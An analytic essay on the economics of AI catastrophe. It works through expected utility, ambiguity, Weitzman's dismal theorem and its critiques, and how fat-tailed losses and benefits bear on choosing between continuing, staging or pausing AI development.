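# Fat tails, ambiguity and robust decision rules in the economics of AI catastrophe

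## The choice to be made and how expected utility handles it

The economics of AI catastrophe is a young field that studies how fast a society should develop advanced artificial intelligence, given that the technology might make people far richer and healthier but might also kill them. The danger could come from misuse, such as an engineered virus, or from AI systems that escape human control. Economists mostly treat the choice as a planning problem and apply the expected utility rule. For each policy, a planner multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the policy with the highest total.

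The probabilities are hard to estimate because nobody has watched a civilisation build machines cleverer than itself, and experts disagree widely about how likely the attempt is to end badly. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when probabilities are disputed or missing, and economists have studied outcomes so extreme that they dominate any average. Few published models apply this work to AI, so much of the comparison here relies on a small example with invented numbers. The expected-utility answer comes first because every other rule departs from it.

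### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) complained that people used the word "risk" both for a quantity they can measure and for something they cannot. He kept "risk" for the first and used "uncertainty" for the second.

Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. A gambler can work out the odds of a fair die from the die itself. An insurer has to work out the odds of a house fire by counting past fires in similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only make an estimate, because the decision is so nearly unique that there is no useful table of similar cases. Knight cared about the difference because a business can pool measurable risks. With enough houses insured, fire losses become a regular cost like rent. The manufacturer's gamble does not average out in that way, and Knight thought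 this was where profit came from. The risk of a catastrophe affecting all of humanity is even harder to pool, since there are no past cases to count and nobody outside humanity to share the loss.

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to show what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, as was the price of copper twenty years ahead. About such things, he wrote, "We simply do not know." But people still have to act, so they behave as if they had added up every advantage and disadvantage, each multiplied by its probability. Since they don't know the probabilities, they rely on conventions, assuming that the future will resemble the present or copying what everyone else believes. Keynes thought these conventions flimsy and liable to collapse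 without warning.

Later writers use *risk* for uncertainty in which the probabilities are known or agreed, and *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, for uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know or agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. If two forecasters mean the same thing by "AI catastrophe" but put its chance at 5% and 35%, a planner who consults them faces ambiguity. If the forecasters also disagree about how AI systems come to have goals, or suspect that the worst outcome is one nobody has thought of, the uncertainty is deep.

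### Why a choice might imply a probability

To calculate an action's expected utility, the planner assigns a single probability to each possible state of the world, multiplies it by the action's utility in that state, and adds up the results. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, on a scale that already includes the planner's attitude to risk.

Knight's manufacturer might object that no such probability exists. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard answer in 1954, starting from a person's choices and imposing consistency conditions on them. One condition is that the person can rank all the available actions without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another, the sure-thing principle, holds that if two actions give the same result in some state of the world, that state should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all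 the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. These probabilities describe the person and need not match any frequency in the world.

In principle, an observer can infer a person's probabilities from their bets. The observer offers a choice between $100 if advanced AI proves dangerous and a lottery ticket that pays $100 with a known chance, then varies that chance until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at 20%, the person's probability of danger is 20%. Milton Friedman sided with Savage and rejected Knight's distinction altogether, writing in 1976 that economists may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event. Some economists still defend ordinary cost-benefit analysis on this ground.

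Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will cause human extinction, so the probability someone assigns to it would have to be inferred from their choices between policies. Such a choice can imply a probability without giving anyone a reason to believe it. For example, a minister who approves a new model acts as if the danger is below some level, but the approval isn't evidence that the danger is that low.

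### Three policies and two states of the world

Suppose a government can adopt one of three policies. *Continue* means developing AI at full speed, *Staged* means developing it in limited steps with tests, and *Pause* means halting development. Advanced AI is either safe or dangerous, and the government has to choose before anyone finds out which. The probability that it is dangerous is p. The payoffs are in units of welfare and are illustrative, not estimates.

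| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 130 | 0 | 130 − 130p |
| Staged | 120 | 60 | 120 − 60p |
| Pause | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Continue earns the most if all goes well and loses everything if it does not. Staged gives up 10 units in the good case, but its tests save 60 in the bad one. Pause yields 100 either way because the dangerous system never gets built. This assumption favors Pause, since a halt can have bad outcomes of its own, but it keeps the arithmetic simple for now.

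These payoffs are in units of utility, so they already account for the planner's aversion to risk. Assigning 100 to the certain outcome, 130 to the best one and 0 to the disaster implies that the planner would be indifferent between 100 for sure and a gamble with a 10/13 chance of 130 and a 3/13 chance of 0. Anyone who finds that gamble reckless should revise the payoffs before considering a different decision rule.

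The thresholds follow from the last column. Continue and Staged tie when 130 − 130p = 120 − 60p, which gives p = 1/7, or about 14.3%. Staged and Pause tie when 120 − 60p = 100, which gives p = 1/3. The planner should continue if p is below 1/7, go in stages if it is between 1/7 and 1/3, and pause if it is above 1/3.

In Savage's terms, a government that knowingly picks Staged from this menu reveals that its p is between 14.3% and 33.3%. Because the interval is wide, people with quite different forecasts can agree on what to do. It also means that more research on p is worth little to this planner unless it might move the estimate across a threshold.

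The best choice also depends on which options are available. Without Staged, the planner compares 130 − 130p with 100 and switches from Continue to Pause at p = 3/13, or about 23.1%. At p = 20%, the planner should choose Continue, which yields 104, over Pause, which yields 100. If Staged is available, the planner should choose it instead, because it yields 108. A public debate limited to racing ahead or stopping can therefore settle on a policy that neither side would choose from a longer list.

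### Why only the average forecast counts

Suppose the planner is also unsure of p. One forecaster says 5%, another says 35%, and the planner finds them equally credible. At 5%, Continue is best, with a value of 123.5 against 117 for Staged and 100 for Pause. At 35%, Pause is best, with 100 against 99 for Staged and 84.5 for Continue. Neither forecaster would recommend Staged, but it is best when the planner averages each policy's value across the two forecasts, with 108 against 104 for Continue and 100 for Pause.

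A planner who is certain that p is 20% would get the same totals. For any policy that yields S if AI is safe and D if it is dangerous, expected utility is S − p(S − D), which is a straight line in p. The average of a straight line over several values of p equals its value at their average, so the planner can replace any spread of opinion with its mean without changing the ranking of policies. A panel that unanimously puts p at 20% therefore leads to the same decision as a panel split between members who are nearly certain AI is safe and members who are nearly certain it is dangerous, provided the split panel's mean is also 20%.

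One of the two conditions for this result is that the payoffs are linear in the uncertain quantity, as they are here. They would not be linear if the forecasters disagreed about a yearly risk that builds up over decades, because the chance of surviving many years is a nonlinear function of the yearly rate. The planner would still need only the mean chance of catastrophe over the whole period, but calculating it from the mean yearly rate would give the wrong answer.

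The other condition is that the planner learns nothing before acting. If the planner could first find out which forecaster was right, they would continue in the 5% case and get 123.5, and pause in the 35% case and get 100. The average would be 111.75 instead of 108. The forecasters' disagreement would then matter, because the more they disagree, the more there is to learn from finding out who is right.

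Many people object to the result itself. Knight wrote that action depends as much on someone's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is, and he treated these as separate judgements. Expected utility combines them into one number, while ambiguity-averse rules keep them separate. A planner guarding against the 35% forecast would choose Pause, by 100 to 99, even though the average forecast is still 20% and expected utility favours Staged. One of the main disputes between supporters of the rival rules is whether this choice is prudent or mistaken.

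### Expected utility applied to AI

Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the most direct expected-utility calculations for AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, final version published 2024) calculates the highest one-time chance of human extinction worth accepting for economic growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. This cutoff is about 35% if the benefit of extra consumption fades slowly (close to logarithmic utility), but 4.9% or 1.9% under two standard assumptions that make it fade faster. If AI also halved death rates, the cutoffs under those same two assumptions would rise to between 25% and 30%, because lower death rates and extinction both affect how long people live.

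A simpler model in the same paper is very sensitive to the probability. With logarithmic utility, a yearly extinction risk of 1% justifies running the AI for 40 years, and a risk of 2% justifies switching it off at once. Jones treats these as separate cases. A planner who thought them equally likely, and had to commit in advance, would run it for about seven and a half years. (That figure is an added calculation, not one of Jones's. Plugging in the average rate of 1.5% gives 6.7 years, a small instance of the curvature problem above.)

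The second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), takes AI development as given and examines safety spending. It starts with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide what a safety measure is worth. American agencies use about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head. This calculation counts only people now alive.

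The spending has to work, of course. In Jones's baseline the extinction risk is 1%, realised after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model's optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones then drew them at random 10 million times from these ranges:

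- extinction risk without spending: 0 to 2%
- share of the risk that spending can remove: 0 to 100%
- share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP: 0 to 99%
- value of a life: $5 million to $15 million
- time until the risk is realised: 5 to 20 years

The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them.

Jones solves for the best spending share separately in each of 10 million draws, as if the planner knew that draw's numbers. A real planner has to pick one share without knowing which draw is true, so the 8.1% is not the right amount to spend under uncertainty. In the three-policy example, the same procedure would select Continue half the time and Pause the other half. It would never select Staged, even though Staged has the highest expected utility.

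The best single share for all the draws at once, with the model otherwise unchanged, is about 10.6% of GDP. Jones does not report this figure; it comes from reworking the model. If only the initial extinction risk were uncertain, the best single share would stay at the baseline 15.8%, because the objective is linear in that risk and the risk averages 1% across its range.

A more basic reason to be careful with these percentages is that their units seem to be mismatched. The formula for risk counts ten years of spending, while the formula for welfare appears to subtract only one year's worth of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, it lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life.

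When both are put on the same footing, the first dollar of baseline spending buys only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount is zero. This calculation is again added here and is not Jones's own. Spending starts to pay once the extinction risk exceeds roughly 2.4%, which is above the top of the range in Jones's main simulation but below the 5% that he cites as the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers. The case for large spending may well survive, but it depends much more on p than the published percentages suggest.

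In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), Jones repeated the average of slightly more than 8% and said he could not give the exact right number, only that it was far above current spending. Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar view with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner would pay heavily to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop the most advanced AI if the risk could not be eliminated. They also describe the probabilities as highly uncertain.

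Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took up that uncertainty when discussing Jones's spending paper at a conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Lashkari wrote both of Jones's models as one problem, in which the planner chooses an action and weights catastrophe and survival by a single probability. To account for ambiguity aversion, Lashkari then wrote a version with a set of probabilities, in which the planner judges each action by the least favourable probability in the set. Lashkari gives the formula in the slides but does not solve it.

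## When extreme outcomes make expected utility break down: Weitzman's dismal theorem

In every calculation so far, the worst outcome has had a finite value, such as the 0 for disaster under Continue. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) considered the case where nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be and past data reveal little about its probability. He proved that safety can then have infinite value under expected utility, a result he called the dismal theorem. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible disasters on the scale of global warming, but he did not model them.

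### When the variance is known

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption per person is 1 today and C in the future, net of all climate damage. Utility has *constant relative risk aversion*, a standard form in which consuming C gives utility C^(1−η)/(1−η). The number η measures how strongly people dislike proportional losses. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−η). With η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. As C approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

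Let Y = ln C, the growth of consumption between the two periods. Marginal utility is then exp(−ηY), and Weitzman measures the cost of uncertainty by its expected value:

E[M] = β E[exp(−ηY)]

Here β discounts the future and is at most 1. E[M] is the amount of consumption the planner would give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future.

Suppose Y follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then

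E[M] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

This is finite for any s, because the bell curve falls toward zero faster than exp(−ηY) rises. But E[M] rises very quickly with s, which appears squared inside an exponential. With η = 2, no average growth and no discounting, a guaranteed future unit is worth 1.65 units today if s is 0.5, 7.4 if s is 1, about 3,000 if s is 2, and about 66 million if s is 3.

### When the planner has to learn the variance

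Now suppose nobody knows s, so the planner has to infer it from n past observations of growth, which loosely represent everything research has found. Bayesian inference also requires a prior, a view of s held before seeing the data. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), because priors of this form do not depend on the units of measurement.

If the true s were much larger than the spread in the data, each observation would have landed surprisingly close to the middle. The chance of that is roughly proportional to 1/s for one observation, and so to s^(−n) for all n. Multiplying by the prior gives a posterior density roughly proportional to s^(−(n+k)), which falls only as a power of s when s is large.

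To forecast Y, the planner averages the bell curves for all the possible values of s, weighting each by its credibility. If v is the average squared deviation in the data, the resulting density is proportional to

[1 + (Y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution, with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom in the usual count. With plenty of data, it closely resembles a bell curve near the middle. But far from the middle, its density falls only as a power of Y, while exp(−ηY) grows exponentially as Y goes to minus infinity. Their product therefore grows too, which makes E[M] infinite.

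No finite amount of data solves this problem. With 20 observations, the data make a spread of 10 roughly 10²⁰ times less credible than a spread of 1, but by the formula above, the larger spread makes a guaranteed future unit about 10⁸⁶ times as valuable. With 100 observations, the loss of credibility outweighs the gain in value at a spread of 10 but not at a spread of 100. Extra observations only raise the spread at which the gain in value overtakes the loss of credibility.

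Weitzman's proof also covers a very wide class of distributions besides the bell curve, including some that would rule out unlimited losses if s were known. Not knowing s is enough to give any of them a fat tail.

The infinity comes from consumption levels so low that people would have died long before reaching them. If n + k is 50, η is 2 and the observed growth rates are modest, the contributions to E[M] keep shrinking until consumption has fallen to about 14 trillionths of today's level, and then start to grow again. (This is the report's own calculation.) For someone who now consumes $50,000 a year, that level is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent a year.

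### A floor under consumption

Weitzman accepts that nobody would pay an infinite price, so he closes the model with a floor D, the level of consumption at which people die. He derives it from the value of a statistical life, the same concept Jones uses for safety spending. Let λ be this value measured in years of consumption. Someone with λ = 100 wants about 10% more consumption this year in return for a 0.1% risk of dying. For η above 1, the floor is

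D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η = 2, this is 1/(1 + λ). Ordinary estimates of λ for individuals are near 100, which sets the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. But λ in the model has to be a value for civilization, or perhaps for life on Earth, which Weitzman presumes is far higher.

The formal theorem is that for any fixed n and k, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. If the planner instead fixes λ, enough data will bring E[M] back to its known-variance value. But nobody knows λ to within a factor of ten, so a planner cannot be sure of having enough data.

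Weitzman gives one example of what this does to willingness to pay. With λ = 1,000 and η = 2, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same calculation for two other values of λ, added here, gives:

| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
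| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

This table covers a single catastrophe with probability q, so it has no fat tail. The share worth paying is λq/(1 + λq), which depends as much on how bad the catastrophe is as on how likely it is.

### How fat the tail has to be

William Nordhaus, whose climate model was one of Weitzman's main targets, thinks the conditions for the theorem are rare. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a planner deciding how far from a fault line people must build. The planner first ignores any earthquake rarer than once in 100 years, then adds the once-in-1,000-years earthquake, then still rarer ones. If the safe distance levels off, rare earthquakes may matter a good deal, but the planner can still find a best policy. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the distance never levels off and no best policy exists.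 The dismal theorem is a case of strong tail dominance.

To find out when expected marginal utility is infinite, Nordhaus assumes that the probability density of very low consumption C shrinks like C^b, where a small b means a fat tail. Expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least 1 + b. Weitzman's power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes his tail much fatter, so his theorem holds for any η above zero.

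Nordhaus looked for such tails in the output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he studied. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for these falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe.

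The margin may be smaller than that. Nordhaus appears to have estimated the exponents from cumulative probabilities, which carry one more power of C than the density does, so his figures already include the 1 in 1 + b. If so, expected marginal utility becomes infinite for the worst disasters once η reaches 2.4, not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses. The most extreme observations also all come from Liberia, so they are weak evidence about a disaster affecting the whole world.

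Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate itself. Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, while admitting that these numbers were "most definitely not based on hard science." Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit of around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of these arguments, Weitzman answered that limiting temperature does not limit the loss of welfare. Antony Millner agrees in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), pointing out that under the usual damage formulas people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood.

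Critics also challenge the prior. Nordhaus objects that scientists do not start from a blank slate, because their views about the climate come mostly from physics. Millner adds that a different principle for representing ignorance leads to an exponential prior for s, which gives large values much less weight than Weitzman's does. That would thin the tail, but in the bell-curve case the expectation would still be infinite, because E[M] rises with exp(½η²s²), which outgrows any ordinary exponential decline. To make the expectation finite, the prior has to fall even faster or rule out large values of s altogether, and a cutoff would have to be justified.

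A fat tail may not justify stricter policy than a thin one, even if it makes expected marginal utility infinite. Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) compares two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 0.0045% under the distribution with a thin exponential tail and 1.7% under the one with a fat Pareto tail. In Pindyck's simple model, where warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T and η is 2, expected marginal utility is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one.

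Pindyck then capped marginal utility, arguing that even total ruin has some finite value. If marginal utility stops rising at 6°C, when people have lost 86% of their consumption, its expected value is 11.2 with the thin tail and only 9.0 with the fat tail. The thin-tailed distribution then justifies the stricter policy because it puts more probability on warming of 2 to 5 degrees. If the cap applies at 20°C instead, the fat tail again gives the higher value, 20.8 compared with 13.0, so the shape of the tail alone does not determine how strict policy should be. (These four values are calculated from Pindyck's formulas.)

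He also asks what a planner should do about several possible catastrophes at once. If society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each of 12 catastrophes on its own, the total is 120% of GDP. The planner therefore has to scale these payments down instead of valuing each danger as if it were the only one.

### Utility with no lower limit

Pindyck's cap works because the infinity depends on the utility function as well as the tail. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, had already shown that under constant relative risk aversion, expected utility can exist for one distribution but not for another that differs only slightly. Weitzman credits Geweke with the first version of the example in which a bell curve turns into a Student-t. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, responded with a more flexible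 family of distributions under which expected utility always exists. This helps a modeler who has reason to believe in that family, but it does not show that the real distribution belongs to it.

The deeper problem predates all of these papers. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function leads to a version of the St. Petersburg paradox. Anyone whose utility has no lower limit can face a gamble in which they lose 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected loss and the list never ends, so the expected loss is infinite.

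When η is 1 or more, a simpler gamble also makes expected utility break down. Zero consumption then has a utility of minus infinity, so any chance of it makes expected utility minus infinity too. Nordhaus illustrates this with a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. The planner would have to pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). No government makes decisions this way, and few people would want one to.

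Kenneth Arrow proved in 1974 that a lower bound on utility solves this problem. Millner explains that if utility increases with consumption, is concave and has a lower bound, then every gamble with a finite expected payoff has a finite expected utility. Marginal utility may still be infinite at zero. With η = 0.5, for example, utility is 2√C, and falling from today's consumption to nothing lowers utility by only 2 units. Weitzman's theorem still applies, because it requires only that η be above zero, so E[M] can be infinite even when the loss of utility is not especially large.

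Millner's preferred fix is to add a constant ν to consumption inside the utility function, which keeps marginal utility finite at zero consumption. In his illustration, with η = 4 and a very fat tail, E[M] falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little after that. He considers the function with ν above 1 a good alternative to the standard one.

Those values, however, imply surprisingly little concern for the destitute. At ν = 1, extra consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone at today's level. At ν = 0.001, it is worth about 4 billion times as much. (Both ratios were calculated for this report.) Most people's views presumably lie in between, where the answer is most sensitive to ν.

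Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that if utility is bounded, changing what happens in sufficiently unlikely events cannot reverse a strict preference between two policies. He takes this to resolve the problem that the dismal theorem poses for policy choice. But the wider the bounds on utility, the more unlikely those events must be. If the worst outcome is 1,000 units below the best, events with a combined probability of 0.5% can shift a policy's expected utility by up to 5 units, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

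Society's utility can be unbounded even if each person's is bounded. Millner constructs a population in which everyone has bounded utility but there is no upper limit on how risk-averse a few people may be. Total welfare can then reach minus infinity while people still have something to consume. He also notes that consumption could hardly fall to almost nothing without people dying, so a planner needs a view on how to value a smaller population or extinction.

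### From an infinite price to a finite purchase

E[M] is the price of the first small unit of protection, so we can't determine from it how much to buy. Horowitz and Lange (2014) showed in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that the best amount to spend is finite in the situations where Weitzman's measure applies.

Suppose the planner can move an amount a of today's consumption into the future with certainty, for example by storing grain that survives every disaster. Future consumption is then at least a, so its marginal utility can never exceed a^(−η). Only the first grain stored has infinite marginal value, and the utility lost by eating less today rises with each further grain. The planner stops storing when the marginal gain equals the marginal loss. Without discounting, and with present consumption set at 1, the planner never stores more than half of today's consumption, however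 fat the tail.

In an example also added by this report, η is 2, and future consumption has a 1% chance of being zero and a 99% chance of being the same as today. E[M] is infinite, but the planner stores only about 13% of current consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is one in a million, the planner stores about 0.6%.

Millner replies that no such store exists. Cutting emissions changes the odds of a climate disaster, but it does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption if disaster comes. In his version, spending affects only how quickly probability declines at higher levels of warming. If some level of spending thins the tail past a certain threshold, the planner must spend at least that much. If no amount of spending does, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility cannot rank them.

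One could cut off the tail at some temperature, find the best policy, and then keep raising the cutoff. Millner shows that if the recommended policies converge in this last case, they converge to spending everything. That would be an absurd basis for policy, and it comes from the unbounded utility function he later rejects. Horowitz and Lange are right that an infinite price need not mean unlimited spending, but their argument depends on a safe asset that a planner facing a global catastrophe may not have.

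### The claim that survives

These objections refute the strongest reading of the theorem, that society should give up nearly everything to avoid a fat-tailed risk. Weitzman himself did not recommend doing so. A fat tail alone is not enough to make expected utility infinite or to justify a stricter policy.

A narrower claim survives. When a disaster could destroy almost everything and has few or no precedents, expected utility can depend heavily on two numbers that the data do not provide: the probability of the very worst outcomes and the value of avoiding them. In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman argued that replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve this problem, because the result then depends on how the modeler cut off the tail. He advised running the cost-benefit analysis anyway, with many assumptions about the extremes, and trusting only the conclusions that hold across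 them. This advice is sensible and does not require abandoning expected utility.

The three-policy example shows the same dependence without any infinities. If Continue's payoff in the dangerous state is −L instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged, Continue beats Staged only if p is below 10/(70 + L). When L = 0, this threshold is the original 14.3%. When L = 130, it is 5%, so even the more optimistic of the two forecasters no longer has a reason to prefer Continue. When L = 1,000, it is 0.9%.

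The threshold between Staged and Pause stays at 33% as long as testing always prevents the full disaster. Suppose instead that when AI is dangerous, testing fails to prevent the disaster one time in a hundred. If L is 10,000, Staged is worth 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −41, if AI is dangerous, and still 120 if AI is safe. Pause is worth 100 either way, so the planner should choose it over Staged once p exceeds 20/161, or about 12%.

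## Checking whether the tail argument applies to AI

Raising L changed the planner's choice, but expected utility still gave an answer because L was always finite. Whether it does so for AI depends on which consequences the planner counts. Extinction is a single outcome, so its expected loss is finite if the planner gives it a finite value. Lesser disasters vary in size, and their losses can have a fat tail. The benefits of AI can have one too, in which case the tail argument favors developing AI faster.

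### Extinction as a single outcome

If the planner assigns extinction a finite loss L, the expected loss is the mean probability of extinction times L. Forecasters may disagree widely about the probability, but it cannot exceed 1, so the expected loss cannot exceed L. Weitzman's expected loss was infinite because marginal utility kept rising as consumption fell ever lower, a decline that extinction would end.

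The analyst still has to choose L. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that extinction sets the lower bound on utility, but warns that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the bound. The American judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion, or about $75,000 for each of the 8 billion people now alive. Valuing each of them at the $10 million that American agencies use would give $80,000 trillion. A 1% chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $6 trillion or $800 trillion, depending on the valuation. A planner can at least check whether the same policy is best under both.

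### Damage that comes in degrees

The Pareto distribution is the simplest fat-tailed model of smaller disasters. It has a minimum loss m and a tail index a, and the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a. A lower index means a fatter tail. The mean is am/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or below.

Suppose m is $1 billion, so the distribution covers only incidents at least that costly. The last column of this table caps each loss at $500 trillion, roughly four years of world output. The numbers are illustrative.

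| Tail index | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 trillion | Mean loss | Mean loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05% | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| 1.01 | 0.09% | $101 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 | 0.10% | infinite | $14 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | infinite | $1.4 trillion |

An analyst would struggle to tell a tail index of 1.1 from one of 1.01. In both cases about half of all incidents cost less than $2 billion, yet the mean cost is nine times higher with an index of 1.01. Separating the two by two standard errors would take 500 to 600 incidents costing at least $1 billion each, far more than AI has caused.

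The cap removes most of the difference. With an index of 1.01, 88% of the uncapped mean of $101 billion comes from losses above $500 trillion. Lowering the index from 1.01 to 1 makes the uncapped mean infinite but raises the capped mean by only about $1 billion. The exact cap also matters little here. At an index of 1, raising it to the $80,000 trillion calculated above for extinction brings the mean to only $19 billion.

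With an index of 0.5, however, the mean is over a trillion dollars even with the lower cap, so the planner still needs to know how fat the tail is over the range of possible losses. A risk-averse planner would also give the largest losses more weight than these dollar averages do.

There is some reason to expect a fat tail. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. These losses would not average out across an insurer's customers the way independent failures would. However, many software developers keep a second company's model as a backup, which limits the damage from a flaw in one.

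Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, because such losses would be too large and too closely correlated for an insurer to spread. They have not estimated a tail index.

### Benefits with a fat tail

Weitzman's distribution for consumption growth, Y, has fat tails on both sides. When η is below 1, utility rises exponentially with Y, so the fat upper tail makes expected utility infinite.

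Such a planner would lose only a finite amount of utility by losing everything, so they would take the gamble at any probability of extinction below 1. Because E[M] is also infinite, they would pay any amount for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption. The same distribution can therefore seem to justify both unlimited caution and haste.

When η is above 1, utility has an upper bound, so the upper tail of Y cannot dominate expected utility. Logarithmic utility, where η is 1, has no upper bound, but it rises so slowly that its expectation would diverge only if Y had an extraordinarily fat upper tail.

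The ceiling on utility matters even if nothing is infinite, and it helps explain why the extinction risk Jones found acceptable was so much lower without logarithmic utility. If utility is bounded, even a *singularity*, in which AI makes consumption infinite, brings only a fairly small gain.

Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and compare permanently higher consumption with staying at today's level. With η = 2, multiplying consumption by 1,000 justifies a 14% chance of extinction, and making it infinite barely raises that figure. With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold increase justifies a 54% chance and a millionfold increase a 70% chance, and the figure approaches 100% as consumption grows further. These percentages were calculated for this report. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner likewise tolerates much more extinction risk when utility is unbounded,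 and the tolerable risk rises with the growth rate that AI makes possible.

In the three-policy example, suppose Continue also has a one-in-a-thousand chance, if AI is safe, of setting off growth worth 100,000 units, which raises its payoff in the safe state from 130 to about 230. If only Continue offers this chance, it is the best policy when p is below 56%, so even the forecaster who says 35% should prefer it. But if Staged offers the same chance, Continue beats Staged only when p is below about 14%, as before. A fat upper tail favors moving at full speed over moving in careful steps only if the careful steps would eliminate the chance of extreme growth or greatly reduce its value.

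### Future generations and tiny probabilities

The loss from extinction is finite only if the planner puts a finite value on the future. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) adds up each year's discounted utility for as long as humanity survives. If every year is equally good, the loss from extinction today is about 20 years' worth of utility at a discount rate of 5%, and 1,000 years' worth at 0.1%. If the rate is zero and the future is endless, the loss is infinite.

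The lecture argues against applying ordinary discount rates to lives. At 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. But without heavy discounting, the value of future lives can become enormous. The lecture cites an estimate in which future people could outnumber everyone born up to now by 10¹⁸ to one. Since about 100 billion people have lived so far, that comes to 10²⁹ future lives.

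If each of those lives counts fully, lowering the chance of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ is worth as much as saving a billion people for certain. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, or even tell whether a given policy would raise or lower it by that amount. Yet even differences this small would determine the planner's choice, because the planner would have to pick the policy with the lowest total chance of extinction, including any risk from delay, and almost ignore its other effects.

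A future that large also requires humanity to become very safe. The lecture quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction over the coming century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last only about another 550 years, which at today's birth rate would mean roughly 70 billion more people. So the case for giving the future overwhelming value depends on both a moral view about people not yet born and a forecast that the danger will mostly pass.

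Critics object that this kind of reasoning makes policy depend on speculation, because any imagined route to extinction, however far-fetched, can outweigh any ordinary benefit. Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of creating a particle that would collapse the Earth into a dense sphere. By this reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, regulators should perhaps have banned the accelerators.

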